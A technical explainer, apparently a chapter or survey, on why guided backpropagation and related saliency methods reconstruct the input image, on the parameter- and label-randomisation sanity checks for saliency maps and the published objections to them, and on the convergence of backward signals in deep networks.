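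The family also includes the threshold rule of Kim and colleagues. They had argued that Nie's analysis doesn't apply to their rule, because the product of activation and signal isn't Gaussian and the threshold varies from layer to layer. The newer theorem doesn't assume a Gaussian product or a constant threshold. But it is about random networks, and Kim and colleagues tested trained ones, with a threshold that only the top 2% of units in a layer exceed. They found that their maps often changed when an attack changed the predicted class.

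Zheng and colleagues tested isotropy on VGG-16 by drawing its weights from three distributions: a Gaussian, a uniform distribution on a ring (isotropic but not Gaussian), and a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 for each weight (not isotropic). They measured the cosine similarity between the saliency map and the image. The ring gave about the same similarity as the Gaussian. The non-isotropic distribution gave significantly lower similarity and distorted the colours, although the image was still visible.

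### Max-pooling and local filters

Deconvolution gives recognisable pictures on VGG-16, although this theory predicts noise. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to max-pooling, which passes the signal back only to the position that held the maximum. If any unit in a pooling window is active, the maximum is at an active unit. The pooling positions therefore contain much of the information in the ReLU masks, which deconvolution otherwise ignores, and its formula becomes approximately that of guided backpropagation.

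The match can't be perfect, because if every unit in the window is inactive, one of them still receives the signal, and if several are active, only one does. Adding more filters doesn't remove these errors, though it can make guided backpropagation's error arbitrarily small. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the texture in deconvolution's pictures.

They confirmed the effect of pooling on a random three-layer CNN with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. Without pooling, only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, and deconvolution gave noise. Adding a max-pooling layer made the cat appear in deconvolution's map too, but didn't change the other two methods' maps.

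The other architectural condition is that each filter must cover only a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer needs on the order of p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in one filter, to bring the average of the masked filters within an error ε of its expected value. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so keeping the error within 0.1 takes a few thousand filters at most. A unit in a fully connected layer has 150,528 weights for the same image, so the same formula gives about 15 million units.

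Their results were consistent with the formula. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods, including guided backpropagation, produced noise. They then shrank the input image to 64 × 64 pixels and kept adding hidden units. The guided backpropagation image improved, but even with 70,000 hidden units it was worse than the one from a CNN with 64 filters. The fully connected layer then had about 860 million weights, while the 64 filters had fewer than 10,000 in total.

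A CNN evidently needs far fewer filters than the formula gives. The estimate is an upper bound, and a picture can be recognisable with an error well above 0.1. Overlap between patches probably also helps. When 7 × 7 filters move two pixels at a time, each pixel away from the border lies in 9 to 16 patches, and adding the patches averages out more of the noise.

A two-layer GCN on Cora is much closer to the fully connected case. Each of its 16 hidden units has a separate weight for each of the 1,433 words, so there are far too few units for a guided map to recover a document's features in this way.

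### What happens in deeper random networks

For deep CNNs, Nie and colleagues write the map in the same form as before, but replace V with the backward signal that arrives at the first hidden layer. Their Proposition 1 states that if all the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, every entry of this signal is also approximately an independent Gaussian with mean zero. The signal then has about the same statistics as V in the three-layer network, so the earlier results still apply. Nie and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of the three methods "will barely change" as networks get deeper.

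Nie and colleagues checked this on a VGG-16 with random weights. The plain gradient gave noise, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph. Apart from subtle visual differences, the results were like those from the three-layer CNN with pooling. A random ResNet-50 gave very similar results, except for some extra grid-like textures that they tentatively attribute to the shortcut connections.

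The proof of Proposition 1 relies on an approximation. The signal at a unit is a sum over the units of the next layer, and each term contains a weight and a mask. The mask depends on that weight, but in a wide layer it also depends on many others, so Nie and colleagues treat the two as independent.

According to Zheng and colleagues, independence no longer holds once there is more than one hidden layer. The argument behind Theorem 1 shows why. At an upper layer, guided backpropagation again keeps only weight vectors that point toward the layer's input, which is now the activations from the layer below. The signal it sends down should therefore resemble those activations, which are never negative, so the signal's mean can't be exactly zero. Each weight affects its own mask only slightly, but these effects all have the same sign and add up.

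If anything, the signal's dependence on the layer's activations improves the recovery of the image. Zheng and colleagues compare two signals arriving at a hidden layer, one proportional to the layer's activations and one with independent random entries. If the layer's weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, the first signal produces a map at least as similar to the image as the second does. Random weight vectors in a wide layer come close to meeting both conditions. In VGG-16, the similarity between map and image rises as more layers use the modified rule.

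So there is good evidence that depth changes little about how the maps look, but weaker evidence that it changes little about the exact signal. This evidence also comes from random networks. In a trained Inception v4, a later relative of Inception v3, Kim and colleagues traced the plain gradient backward and saw background noise that was faint in the upper layers grow toward the input. They attribute this to the repeated multiplication.

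### What training changes

Trained filters point in only some directions. Those in the first layer mostly detect edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them, and guided backpropagation then has nothing to add up for that patch. Higher layers filter out more patches in the same way. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map from a trained network as a partial recovery of the image. The map resembles the output of a simple edge detector, except that guided backpropagation drops some of the background edges that the detector keeps.

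To explain why the partial picture still doesn't depend on the class, they compared the weights of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The histograms were nearly identical, both roughly Gaussian with a small spread. From this they infer that the guided map is almost the same for every unit in the layer. The layers above can only add these maps together with non-negative multipliers, so every class ends up with the same picture. The histograms alone don't establish that the units' maps match, because two units can have the same distribution of weights with the individual weights in completely different positions. The inference also needs the averaging argument from the random case to hold approximately in the trained network.

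More direct evidence comes from networks with only some of their trained weights. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left all the later layers random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. But once they had loaded the first 11 of the 13 convolutional layers, the map was nearly the same whether the network's last five layers, including the one that computes the class scores, were trained or random.

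They also did the reverse, randomising one layer and keeping the trained weights everywhere else. With the first convolutional layer random, the guided map was blurry. With the fifth random, it was clean but kept much of the background, and with the 11th random, it was clean and free of background. The early layers thus have the most influence on the picture. (Randomising weights in Inception v3, from the class scores downward, became the standard test of whether a saliency map depends on the model.)

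The loss of background suggests that trained layers discard information, which researchers can also measure without any saliency method. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct the patch that each convolutional layer had received from that layer's output. In seven of their nine trained classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the share of the variance that a linear reconstruction recovered fell from nearly 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last. (They left out the 1 × 1 convolutions for this comparison.)

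Recovery was lowest where a layer mapped many input dimensions to few outputs, and it wasn't consistently higher or lower with trained weights than with random ones, so training isn't the main cause of that decline. But when Spiridonov and colleagues gave random filters the same share of active outputs as the trained ones, recovery tended to fall. This is compatible with the idea that patches disappear from the guided map because they activate few trained filters.

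### What the masks and pooling positions contain

Two years before Nie and colleagues, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) asked in *Salient deconvolutional networks* how information about the photograph gets into the map. It can get there only through the ReLU masks and the pooling positions, which they call bottleneck information.

They held this information fixed for one photograph and varied the starting point of the backward pass in AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier. They started from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. The maps barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from the deepest layers.

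This was also true of the plain gradient, which appears to contradict the large distances that Nie and colleagues measured. Both findings could be right, because two noisy maps can have their large values in the same region of the image and still differ at almost every pixel. They would then look alike but have a large L2 distance.

To measure how much the bottleneck information reveals about the photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's output, with the masks, the pooling positions or both as extra input. The pooling positions alone gave a 36% lower error than the masks alone, and both together gave a 15% lower error than the pooling positions alone. They compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Keeping the position of each wave and randomising its strength leaves the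 edges in the image visible. Similarly, masks and pooling positions record where the filters were active but not how strongly.

The plain gradient uses both kinds of bottleneck information, the pooling positions and the pattern of active units, but its picture is still fuzzy, so this information alone isn't enough for a clear one. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight versions of the backward pass, with and without each kind of information and a step that deletes negative signals. They recovered the edges of the object only when they included that step. Guided backpropagation's rule still gave a recognisable picture when they discarded the pooling positions and put each value in the centre of its window. Springenberg and colleagues write that, under this rule, the pattern of active units "substitutes the switches", which are the recorded pooling positions.

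The plain gradient and guided backpropagation are still useful for locating the object that the network has detected, even though the choice of class score has little effect on where they point. Mahendran and Vedaldi used these two methods and deconvolution to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 ImageNet images. They scored the result by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area. With VGG-16, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both scored about 56, close to the 57 of an earlier system trained with much more detailed labels. Deconvolution scored 48, barely better than the 46 from using the same fixed blob for every image.

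### Class information that remains in guided maps

Gu and Tresp looked for small differences between the maps for different classes. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on photographs that contain several kinds of object, and made guided maps for two of the classes in each photograph. The two maps had zeros in almost exactly the same places, but their average values before rescaling differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average. Published maps don't show this difference because researchers rescale each map before displaying it.

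A difference in the average doesn't identify which pixels matter for which class, since it could come from multiplying the whole map by a constant. Gu and Tresp therefore rescaled each colour channel of the two maps to the same total, subtracted one map from the other, and kept the positive part. The new maps did change when an adversarial attack changed the prediction. In attacked images, altering the pixels that these maps ranked highest restored more of the network's accuracy than altering the pixels that other methods ranked highest.

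In the example with eight filters, the guided maps were (3, 1) for class A and (1, 3) for class B. They already have the same total, and subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −2), the plain gradient for class A. The match is exact only because the two classes have opposite output weights. Subtraction should still help more generally, because it cancels the recovered image, which both maps share, and leaves the part that depends on the class.

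## Inception v3 with randomised weights: the sanity checks and the objections to them

A saliency map can look like the photograph and still depend on what the network has learned. To test for this dependence, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a trained network with maps from a network of the same design that had learned nothing useful. In the parameter randomisation test, they replaced trained weights with random ones. In the label randomisation test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels.

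Both tests are minimal requirements. An engineer who uses maps to find out why a network makes mistakes needs them to differ between a good network and a broken one. Similarly, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same maps as a properly trained network, the maps can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the check a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

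### The networks and the procedure

The main network was a pre-trained Inception v3 with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9% on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights in 17 steps, block by block from the class scores down to the input, and compared a new saliency map with the original after each step. In this cascading version, the blocks randomised in earlier steps stayed random. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

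"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also used two much smaller networks, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). One was a CNN with two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units before the class scores. The other was a fully connected network with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. The backward signal crosses three ReLU masks in the small CNN and two in the fully connected network.

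"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using rank correlation with and without absolute values. For ImageNet, it added SSIM and a measure that compares the directions of edges in the two maps. To calibrate these measures, it compared plain gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the small networks until their predictions matched the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Unlike a network with random weights, it has had all its layers shaped by training, but it has learned no real connection between images and classes.

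### Results by method

Besides the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, Adebayo and colleagues tested several related methods:

- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel.
- Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a path from a baseline image, usually black, to the actual image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
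- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. It gives each of that layer's feature maps a weight, equal to the average derivative of the class score over the map's positions, then adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps the positive part. This produces a coarse picture of the important regions.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

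| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | no separate verdict | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | visible change, but the map still marks most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no change | no separate verdict |
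| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | signs change, image structure stays | signs change, image structure stays |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. They didn't test deconvolution. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) later included it in a parameter test on VGG-16, and it failed too.

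The most striking failure comes from an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from bone X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues made a guided backpropagation map from the trained network and another after replacing all its weights with random ones. They could hardly tell the two maps apart.

The verdicts in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" don't follow from the similarity scores alone. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM have similar SSIM values, all at the top of the range, yet Grad-CAM passes and the other two fail. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and coarse, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves. The paper's summary also describes some methods as independent of the training data, which goes further than the label test supports, because guided backpropagation's map visibly changed when the labels were shuffled.

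### An error in the original code

Sixt and colleagues couldn't reproduce the guided backpropagation maps for Inception v3 and traced the discrepancy to an error in Adebayo and colleagues' code. The error kept the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomised.

Guided backpropagation still failed in Sixt and colleagues' own runs. When they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, and even some of the convolutional layers, its maps kept an SSIM close to 1. The error therefore casts doubt on the claim that the maps never change, but not on the claim that they ignore the layers near the output. Nie and colleagues had found the same pattern when they randomised single layers of VGG-16.

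A later test on Inception v3 seems to contradict the earlier finding. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomised one layer at a time in five image classifiers and compared the maps for 900 ImageNet images. Every method passed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

However, Sriram and Conati's criterion was very easy to meet. They counted a map as changed if its SSIM with the original fell below 0.99, a threshold from research on how people rate the quality of degraded pictures. People in that research rated pictures with an SSIM between 0.95 and 0.99 as "good" matches. To pass overall, a method needed an average 1 − SSIM of at least 0.01 across all layers and images. With the 17 Inception v3 blocks in their test, a method could return exactly the same map after 16 randomisations and still pass if the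 remaining one lowered SSIM to 0.8, because 0.2/17 is about 0.012.

Guided backpropagation had its lowest scores on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and higher ones on Inception v3 and MobileNetV2, a compact classifier for phones. Sriram and Conati suggest that the last two networks are more sensitive because they split large convolutions into smaller ones and so behave like shallower networks.

The software may be a simpler explanation. Sriram and Conati used Captum, whose guided backpropagation changes the backward rule only at standard ReLU modules. PyTorch's usual version of Inception v3 calls its ReLUs as functions, and its MobileNetV2 uses a capped variant called ReLU6. Captum's guided backpropagation would therefore return the plain gradient for both networks. VGG-16 and the ResNets use standard ReLU modules. If Sriram and Conati used the usual versions, the higher scores on Inception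 v3 and MobileNetV2 are scores for the plain gradient and are unrelated to depth.

### Signs and absolute values

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the verdict depends on whether one keeps the signs. A small example shows why. Take an image of four pixels with brightness (0, 1, 5, 10) and two unrelated gradients, (0.9, 0.8, −0.6, 0.7) and (−0.4, −0.6, 0.7, 0.5). Multiplying each gradient by the image gives

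- (0, 0.8, −3, 7)
- (0, −0.6, 3.5, 5)

Both maps rank the pixels from darkest to brightest when the signs are ignored, so their rank correlation is 1, but it falls to 0.2 when the signs are included. The size of each entry depends mostly on the image, and its sign depends on the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues found that the image dominates such products especially when much of it is black, as in MNIST.

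The same thing happened on Inception v3. The signed rank correlation for both methods fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, as it did for the plain gradient. But the absolute rank correlation stayed higher, and an observer could still make out the bird in the saliency map after several blocks had been randomised. In a published reply, Sundararajan and Taly argued that integrated gradients should be tested with the signs of its attributions kept, in which case it passes.

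The appropriate version depends on how people will use the map. If they read positive values as evidence for a class and negative values as evidence against it, a flipped sign is a real change. If they look at a picture of absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did for the plain gradient, a signed correlation of zero is weak evidence that the picture has changed.

### The comparison with an edge detector

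An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, so it can't explain any prediction. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the methods that failed the sanity checks, resembled it most. Multiplying an image by its own edge map also gave pictures similar to those maps.

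To see where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w. The network applies the filter at every position of a grey image x, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results:

S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ReLU( (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ )

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

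where k and l run over −1, 0 and 1. The gradient thus depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area they are typically all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there. Near an edge, some units switch on or off and the gradient takes a different value.

A single row of pixels is enough to check this. The row below is half dark and half bright, with the same values continuing beyond each end, and the filter is (−1, 3, −1).

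| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | 17 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with filter (−2, 5, −2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | −4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the unit at position 4 is inactive. The gradient is 1 throughout the dark and bright areas and differs only around the edge. Changing the filter to (−2, 5, −2) changes the numbers but not the location of the edge or the order of the pixels. The signed rank correlation between the two gradients is exactly 1, so with these hand-picked filters the plain gradient itself would fail a parameter test.

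Guided backpropagation gives the same map as the plain gradient in this network, because the signal reaching every unit is 1 and there are no negative values to remove. Deconvolution does not apply the ReLU masks, so it returns 1 at every position and the edge disappears. The edges therefore come from the convolution and the ReLU masks, not from guided backpropagation's extra rule. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in stacked convolutional layers.

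A saliency map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is weak evidence alone that the map doesn't depend on what the network learned. The network may rely on the outlines of objects, in which case an accurate map would also consist of edges. The randomisation tests are needed to tell these two cases apart.

### The result in shallow networks

Adebayo and colleagues report that guided backpropagation's map didn't change in any of their networks, including the small ones. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation behaved differently even in the shallow fully connected network, which has only two ReLU masks, one more than the standard GCN.

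When randomising the weights changes the plain gradient's map but not guided backpropagation's, the two methods' maps must differ in the trained network, the randomised one, or both. They might differ only in the randomised network and agree closely in the trained one. A parameter randomisation test therefore can't replace a direct comparison between methods on a trained network.

There is also reason to doubt that guided backpropagation ignored the fully connected network's weights as completely as it appeared to. By the argument that explains image recovery in random networks, a single Gaussian layer of 2,500 units above a 784-pixel image would give a guided map with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the image. The rest would be noise that depends on the particular random weights. Such a map should differ noticeably from the trained network's map, even with a second hidden layer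 on top. The coding error may have hidden part of this change, because it affected the early layers and a network with two hidden layers has few other layers.

### Trained and untrained networks side by side

In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion, that guided backpropagation does depend on the network's parameters. They compared its maps for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with random weights, after ordinary training, and after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The maps differed greatly between the three conditions. They also released the code for their experiments.

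They needed this to be true because they used guided backpropagation to study how adversarial training changes a classifier. In their maps, the ordinary network responded to fine textures such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing, while the adversarially trained one responded mainly to strong edges.

Itazuri and colleagues then tested this difference without saliency maps, by giving the networks images whose textures had been replaced but whose outlines were unchanged. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 11.1% of them correctly and the ordinary one 6.9%, although the ordinary network was more accurate on normal images (75.8% against 71.5%). The adversarially trained network also did better on images filtered to remove weak edges. At least in this case, the guided maps had reflected a real difference between two trained networks.

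Itazuri and colleagues judged the maps by eye and gave no similarity scores. More importantly, they replaced the weights of the whole network, including the early layers. The image-recovery explanation already predicts that this would change the maps, because trained early layers remove background that random ones keep. The cascading test instead randomises the layers near the class scores first. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the parameters, as Itazuri and colleagues say, without depending on the layers that decide between classes. They accept that the method doesn't distinguish between classes, but argue that this didn't matter for their purpose.

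### When the object is the only evidence

Another objection is that the images themselves can make the maps for a trained and a random network match, even if the method takes full account of the network. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A good map for the trained network should mark the digit. A good map for the random network should mark it too, because with the rest of the image black, that network also responds to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, because its photographs usually show one centred object.

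They describe this as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the network learns and which images researchers use to test it, so similar maps may be due to the task. Their remedy is to measure the difference between trained and random networks over several tasks that the same image could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ ( M(x; trained on t) − M(x; random) ) · P(t | x)

Here M is the saliency map, t is a task, and P(t | x) is the probability of that task given the image x.

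They built tasks in which the right map was known and differed from a picture of everything in the image:

- In one task, they deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation's map from this network was clearly different from the map from a random one.
- In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. The maps marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
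- For natural images, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, so a network had to ignore the other photograph. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. Its maps covered only the relevant photograph, while maps from a random ResNet-18 and from the network before fine-tuning covered both.

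The plain gradient and guided backpropagation did equally well on all of these. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

Their examples do show that guided backpropagation differs from an edge detector, which would always mark both photographs. Like Itazuri and colleagues, however, they compared whole networks. Training a network to ignore one photograph can make its early layers suppress the features that only that photograph contains, and the photograph would then disappear from the guided map even if the map didn't depend on the class scores. Testing whether the last layers matter would require randomising the fine-tuned network from the top down. They also chose the displayed examples to illustrate the point and report no average similarity over many images.

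They acknowledge a weakness in their revised test. If a single artificial task is enough to show that a method responds to training, most methods will pass and the test won't distinguish between them. They recommend comparing methods on the task at hand, using artificial images for which the right answer is known.

### What randomising from the top leaves intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues, starts from a conflict between two tests of saliency maps, one that randomises the network's parameters and one that alters the image. For the second test, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions with the highest saliency one after another and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation scored substantially better on this deletion test, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, than the plain gradient, gradient × input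 and integrated gradients, but much worse than all three on the parameter test.

The first of their two explanations is that the similarity measures reward noise. They prove that uncorrelated noise minimises the expected SSIM, so a method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get a nearly perfect score on the sanity check. The plain gradient genuinely passes, since it always gives the same map for the same network and image, and in a linear model it consists of the weights themselves. But its low similarity score is partly due to the noisiness of the map, and nobody can tell from the score how much.

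The other explanation is that the lower layers limit how much a map ought to change. The network can be written as S(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the randomised layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whatever g is, so an accurate map gives that pixel a score of zero before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest five times, and used layer-wise relevance propagation to make the maps. The surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course stayed unimportant in the maps every time.

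They also argue that a random layer tends to preserve the importance of strongly active units. Suppose one group of units has activations at least K times as large as those of another group, and a unit in the next layer adds them all up with random Gaussian weights. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( K / √(n_weak / n_strong) )

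where n_weak and n_strong are the sizes of the two groups. With groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. If there are 100 weak units for every strong one, it rises to 25%, so a few strong units are much less dominant among many weak ones.

Going from activations to saliency requires the further assumption that an input that contributes more to a unit gets a larger score. Binder and colleagues prove this for gradient × input, for one form of layer-wise relevance propagation and for Shapley values, which divide the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. They don't prove it for guided backpropagation, but note that its maps look consistent with the result. Image recovery explains more directly why guided backpropagation is insensitive to randomised weights. Zheng and colleagues likewise attribute this insensitivity to the backward pass lining up with each layer's input,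 which happens with both random and trained weights.

Residual connections cause a separate problem when researchers randomise one layer at a time. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolution in one of the last blocks of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal takes the shortcut around the block. In that case, a saliency map that hardly changes is correct. The version of Inception v3 that Adebayo and colleagues used has no such shortcuts, so this objection doesn't apply to their result.

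The importance of the conflict with the deletion score depends on how much one trusts that score. Binder and colleagues admit that blurring a patch makes an image unlike anything in the training data. Different ways of removing a patch also give different results. Sixt and colleagues point to an experiment by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the network on the altered images. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly, and both did worse than removing pixels at random.

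A map can also get a good deletion score without depending on the network. If a photograph contains one object, deleting the highest-scoring regions of any map that marks the object will lower the prediction. The results of both tests on guided backpropagation can therefore be correct, since its maps may locate the object well and still carry little information about how the last layers use it.

### What a pass and a fail allow one to conclude

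Binder and colleagues accept the parameter test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects a map, but they object to using the similarity scores to rank methods that pass. They suggest comparing only the pixels that the lower layers respond to and leaving out the part of the map that comes through residual shortcuts, though researchers would have to adapt both refinements to each architecture. According to Zheng and colleagues, other revisions concern how researchers process the maps before comparing them, which task they choose, and how they reduce noise by repeated sampling.

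Passing the test shows that the map depends in some way on the randomised part of the network, but not that the highlighted pixels are the ones that matter. People still draw the stronger conclusion. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading test to HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable. The paper took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although random numbers would have produced an equally low similarity.

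Failing a sanity check is more informative than passing one, provided that the randomisation changed the network's output and the code is correct. If randomising the last layers changes the class scores but not the map, then the map can't show why the network preferred one class to another. Guided backpropagation's failure on VGG-16 supports this conclusion, but not the broader claim that the map contains nothing about the trained network. Itazuri and colleagues' comparison contradicts that claim.

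Neither result necessarily holds for other networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) used a noise-averaged form of guided backpropagation to explain the positions of the boxes that detectors draw around objects. With all weights randomised, the method failed on Faster R-CNN but not on the other detectors tested. A failure on Inception v3 or VGG-16 is therefore a reason to test guided backpropagation on a graph network, but not proof that it will fail there.

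## A small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50: how later layers lose influence

Randomising the last layers of VGG-16 hardly changes guided backpropagation's saliency map. The signal those layers send back does change, so the difference must shrink before it reaches the image. Sixt and colleagues measured how quickly it shrinks, layer by layer, in one shallow image classifier and two deep ones.

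The shallow network has four convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The deep networks were VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Each test used 200 validation images.

| | CIFAR-10 network | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 6 | 16 | 50 |
| Fully connected layers | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ReLUs between class score and image | 5 | 15 | 17 to 49, depending on the route |
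| Max-pooling steps | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Residual connections | no | no | yes |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The networks differ in much more than depth, so a contrast between them can't by itself show that depth is the cause.

### Three measurements

Two of the measurements use SSIM to compare finished saliency maps. One compares the map for the true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The other is the parameter randomisation test, carried out from the last layer down.

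The third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, looks inside the backward pass. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a photograph and keep all its weights and activations.
2. At a chosen layer, discard the real backward signal and put a vector of random Gaussian numbers in its place.
3. Pass this vector back toward the image under the rule being tested.
4. Repeat with another random vector, and compute the cosine similarity between the two signals at every lower layer.

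Two random vectors in a wide layer are almost at right angles, so the similarity starts near 0. If it reaches 1 in a lower layer, the two signals point in the same direction there, and nothing above the chosen layer can change that direction.

This avoids two of the problems with parameter randomisation. The network stays intact, so its activations don't change, and a noisy map doesn't score better just because its noise changes each time. But random vectors may differ from each other more than the signals backpropagated from two real classes do.

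Sixt and colleagues compute one similarity for each position in a convolutional layer and report the median. The result therefore reflects the mix of features at each position, but not how strong the signal is there compared with other positions. In the input image, each position has only three numbers, one per colour channel, and this alone makes the similarity jump.

### Results on the deep networks

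Deconvolution and guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for the true class and the random one. Methods like these had an SSIM very close to 1, while methods that responded to the class scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The high values are more informative, because noise alone can lower SSIM.

In the parameter test on VGG-16, the maps from SmoothGrad and from gradient × input changed as soon as the last fully connected layer was random. (Gradient × input appears there under another name, LRP-z, which gives the same map in a network of ReLUs and max-pooling.)

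The convergence of cosine similarity separated the methods in the same way. On VGG-16, the signals converged under deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The plain gradient doesn't converge, and neither does SmoothGrad, which only averages plain gradients.

ResNet-50 gave similar results, but with slightly weaker convergence. The similarity dropped at the residual connections, which makes sense because the shortcut around each block restores any difference between two signals that the block removes.

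Practitioners often combine two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), using one that keeps negative signals in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive one in the convolutional layers. With this combination, the two random signals stayed different through the fully connected layers and then converged within three to five convolutional layers. Randomising the last layers did change the finished maps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, and sometimes by reversing their sign. The fine detail within a region stayed the same. The position-by-position measurement leaves out these region-wide changes.

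Sixt and colleagues conclude that such a method highlights relevant areas well, but that the signals it passes back contain no information about the decision. The second claim is too strong if how strongly a region is highlighted depends on the class. It is true of the fine detail that makes these maps look precise.

### The rank-one theorem

Sixt and colleagues prove that convergence must occur in a long enough chain for a group of methods that includes LRP-α1β0, the form of LRP that uses only positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit that receives a signal of 8, LRP-α1β0 assigns them 6, 2 and 0.

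For a given photograph, each layer of this backward pass multiplies the signal by a fixed matrix with no negative entries. According to the theorem, long products of such matrices approach a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. Any signal from the later layers therefore comes out in the direction of that vector.

Three small matrices are enough to see this, with each row in its own brackets:

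- A₁ = [(3, 1), (1, 2)]
- A₂ = [(2, 1), (1, 3)]
- A₃ = [(2, 1), (1, 1)]

A₁ is the layer nearest the input. Suppose the signal passed down is (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. The maps are then the two columns of the product.

| Layers crossed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 45° |
| A₁A₂ | (7, 4) | (6, 7) | 20° |
| A₁A₂A₃ | (20, 15) | (13, 11) | 3° |

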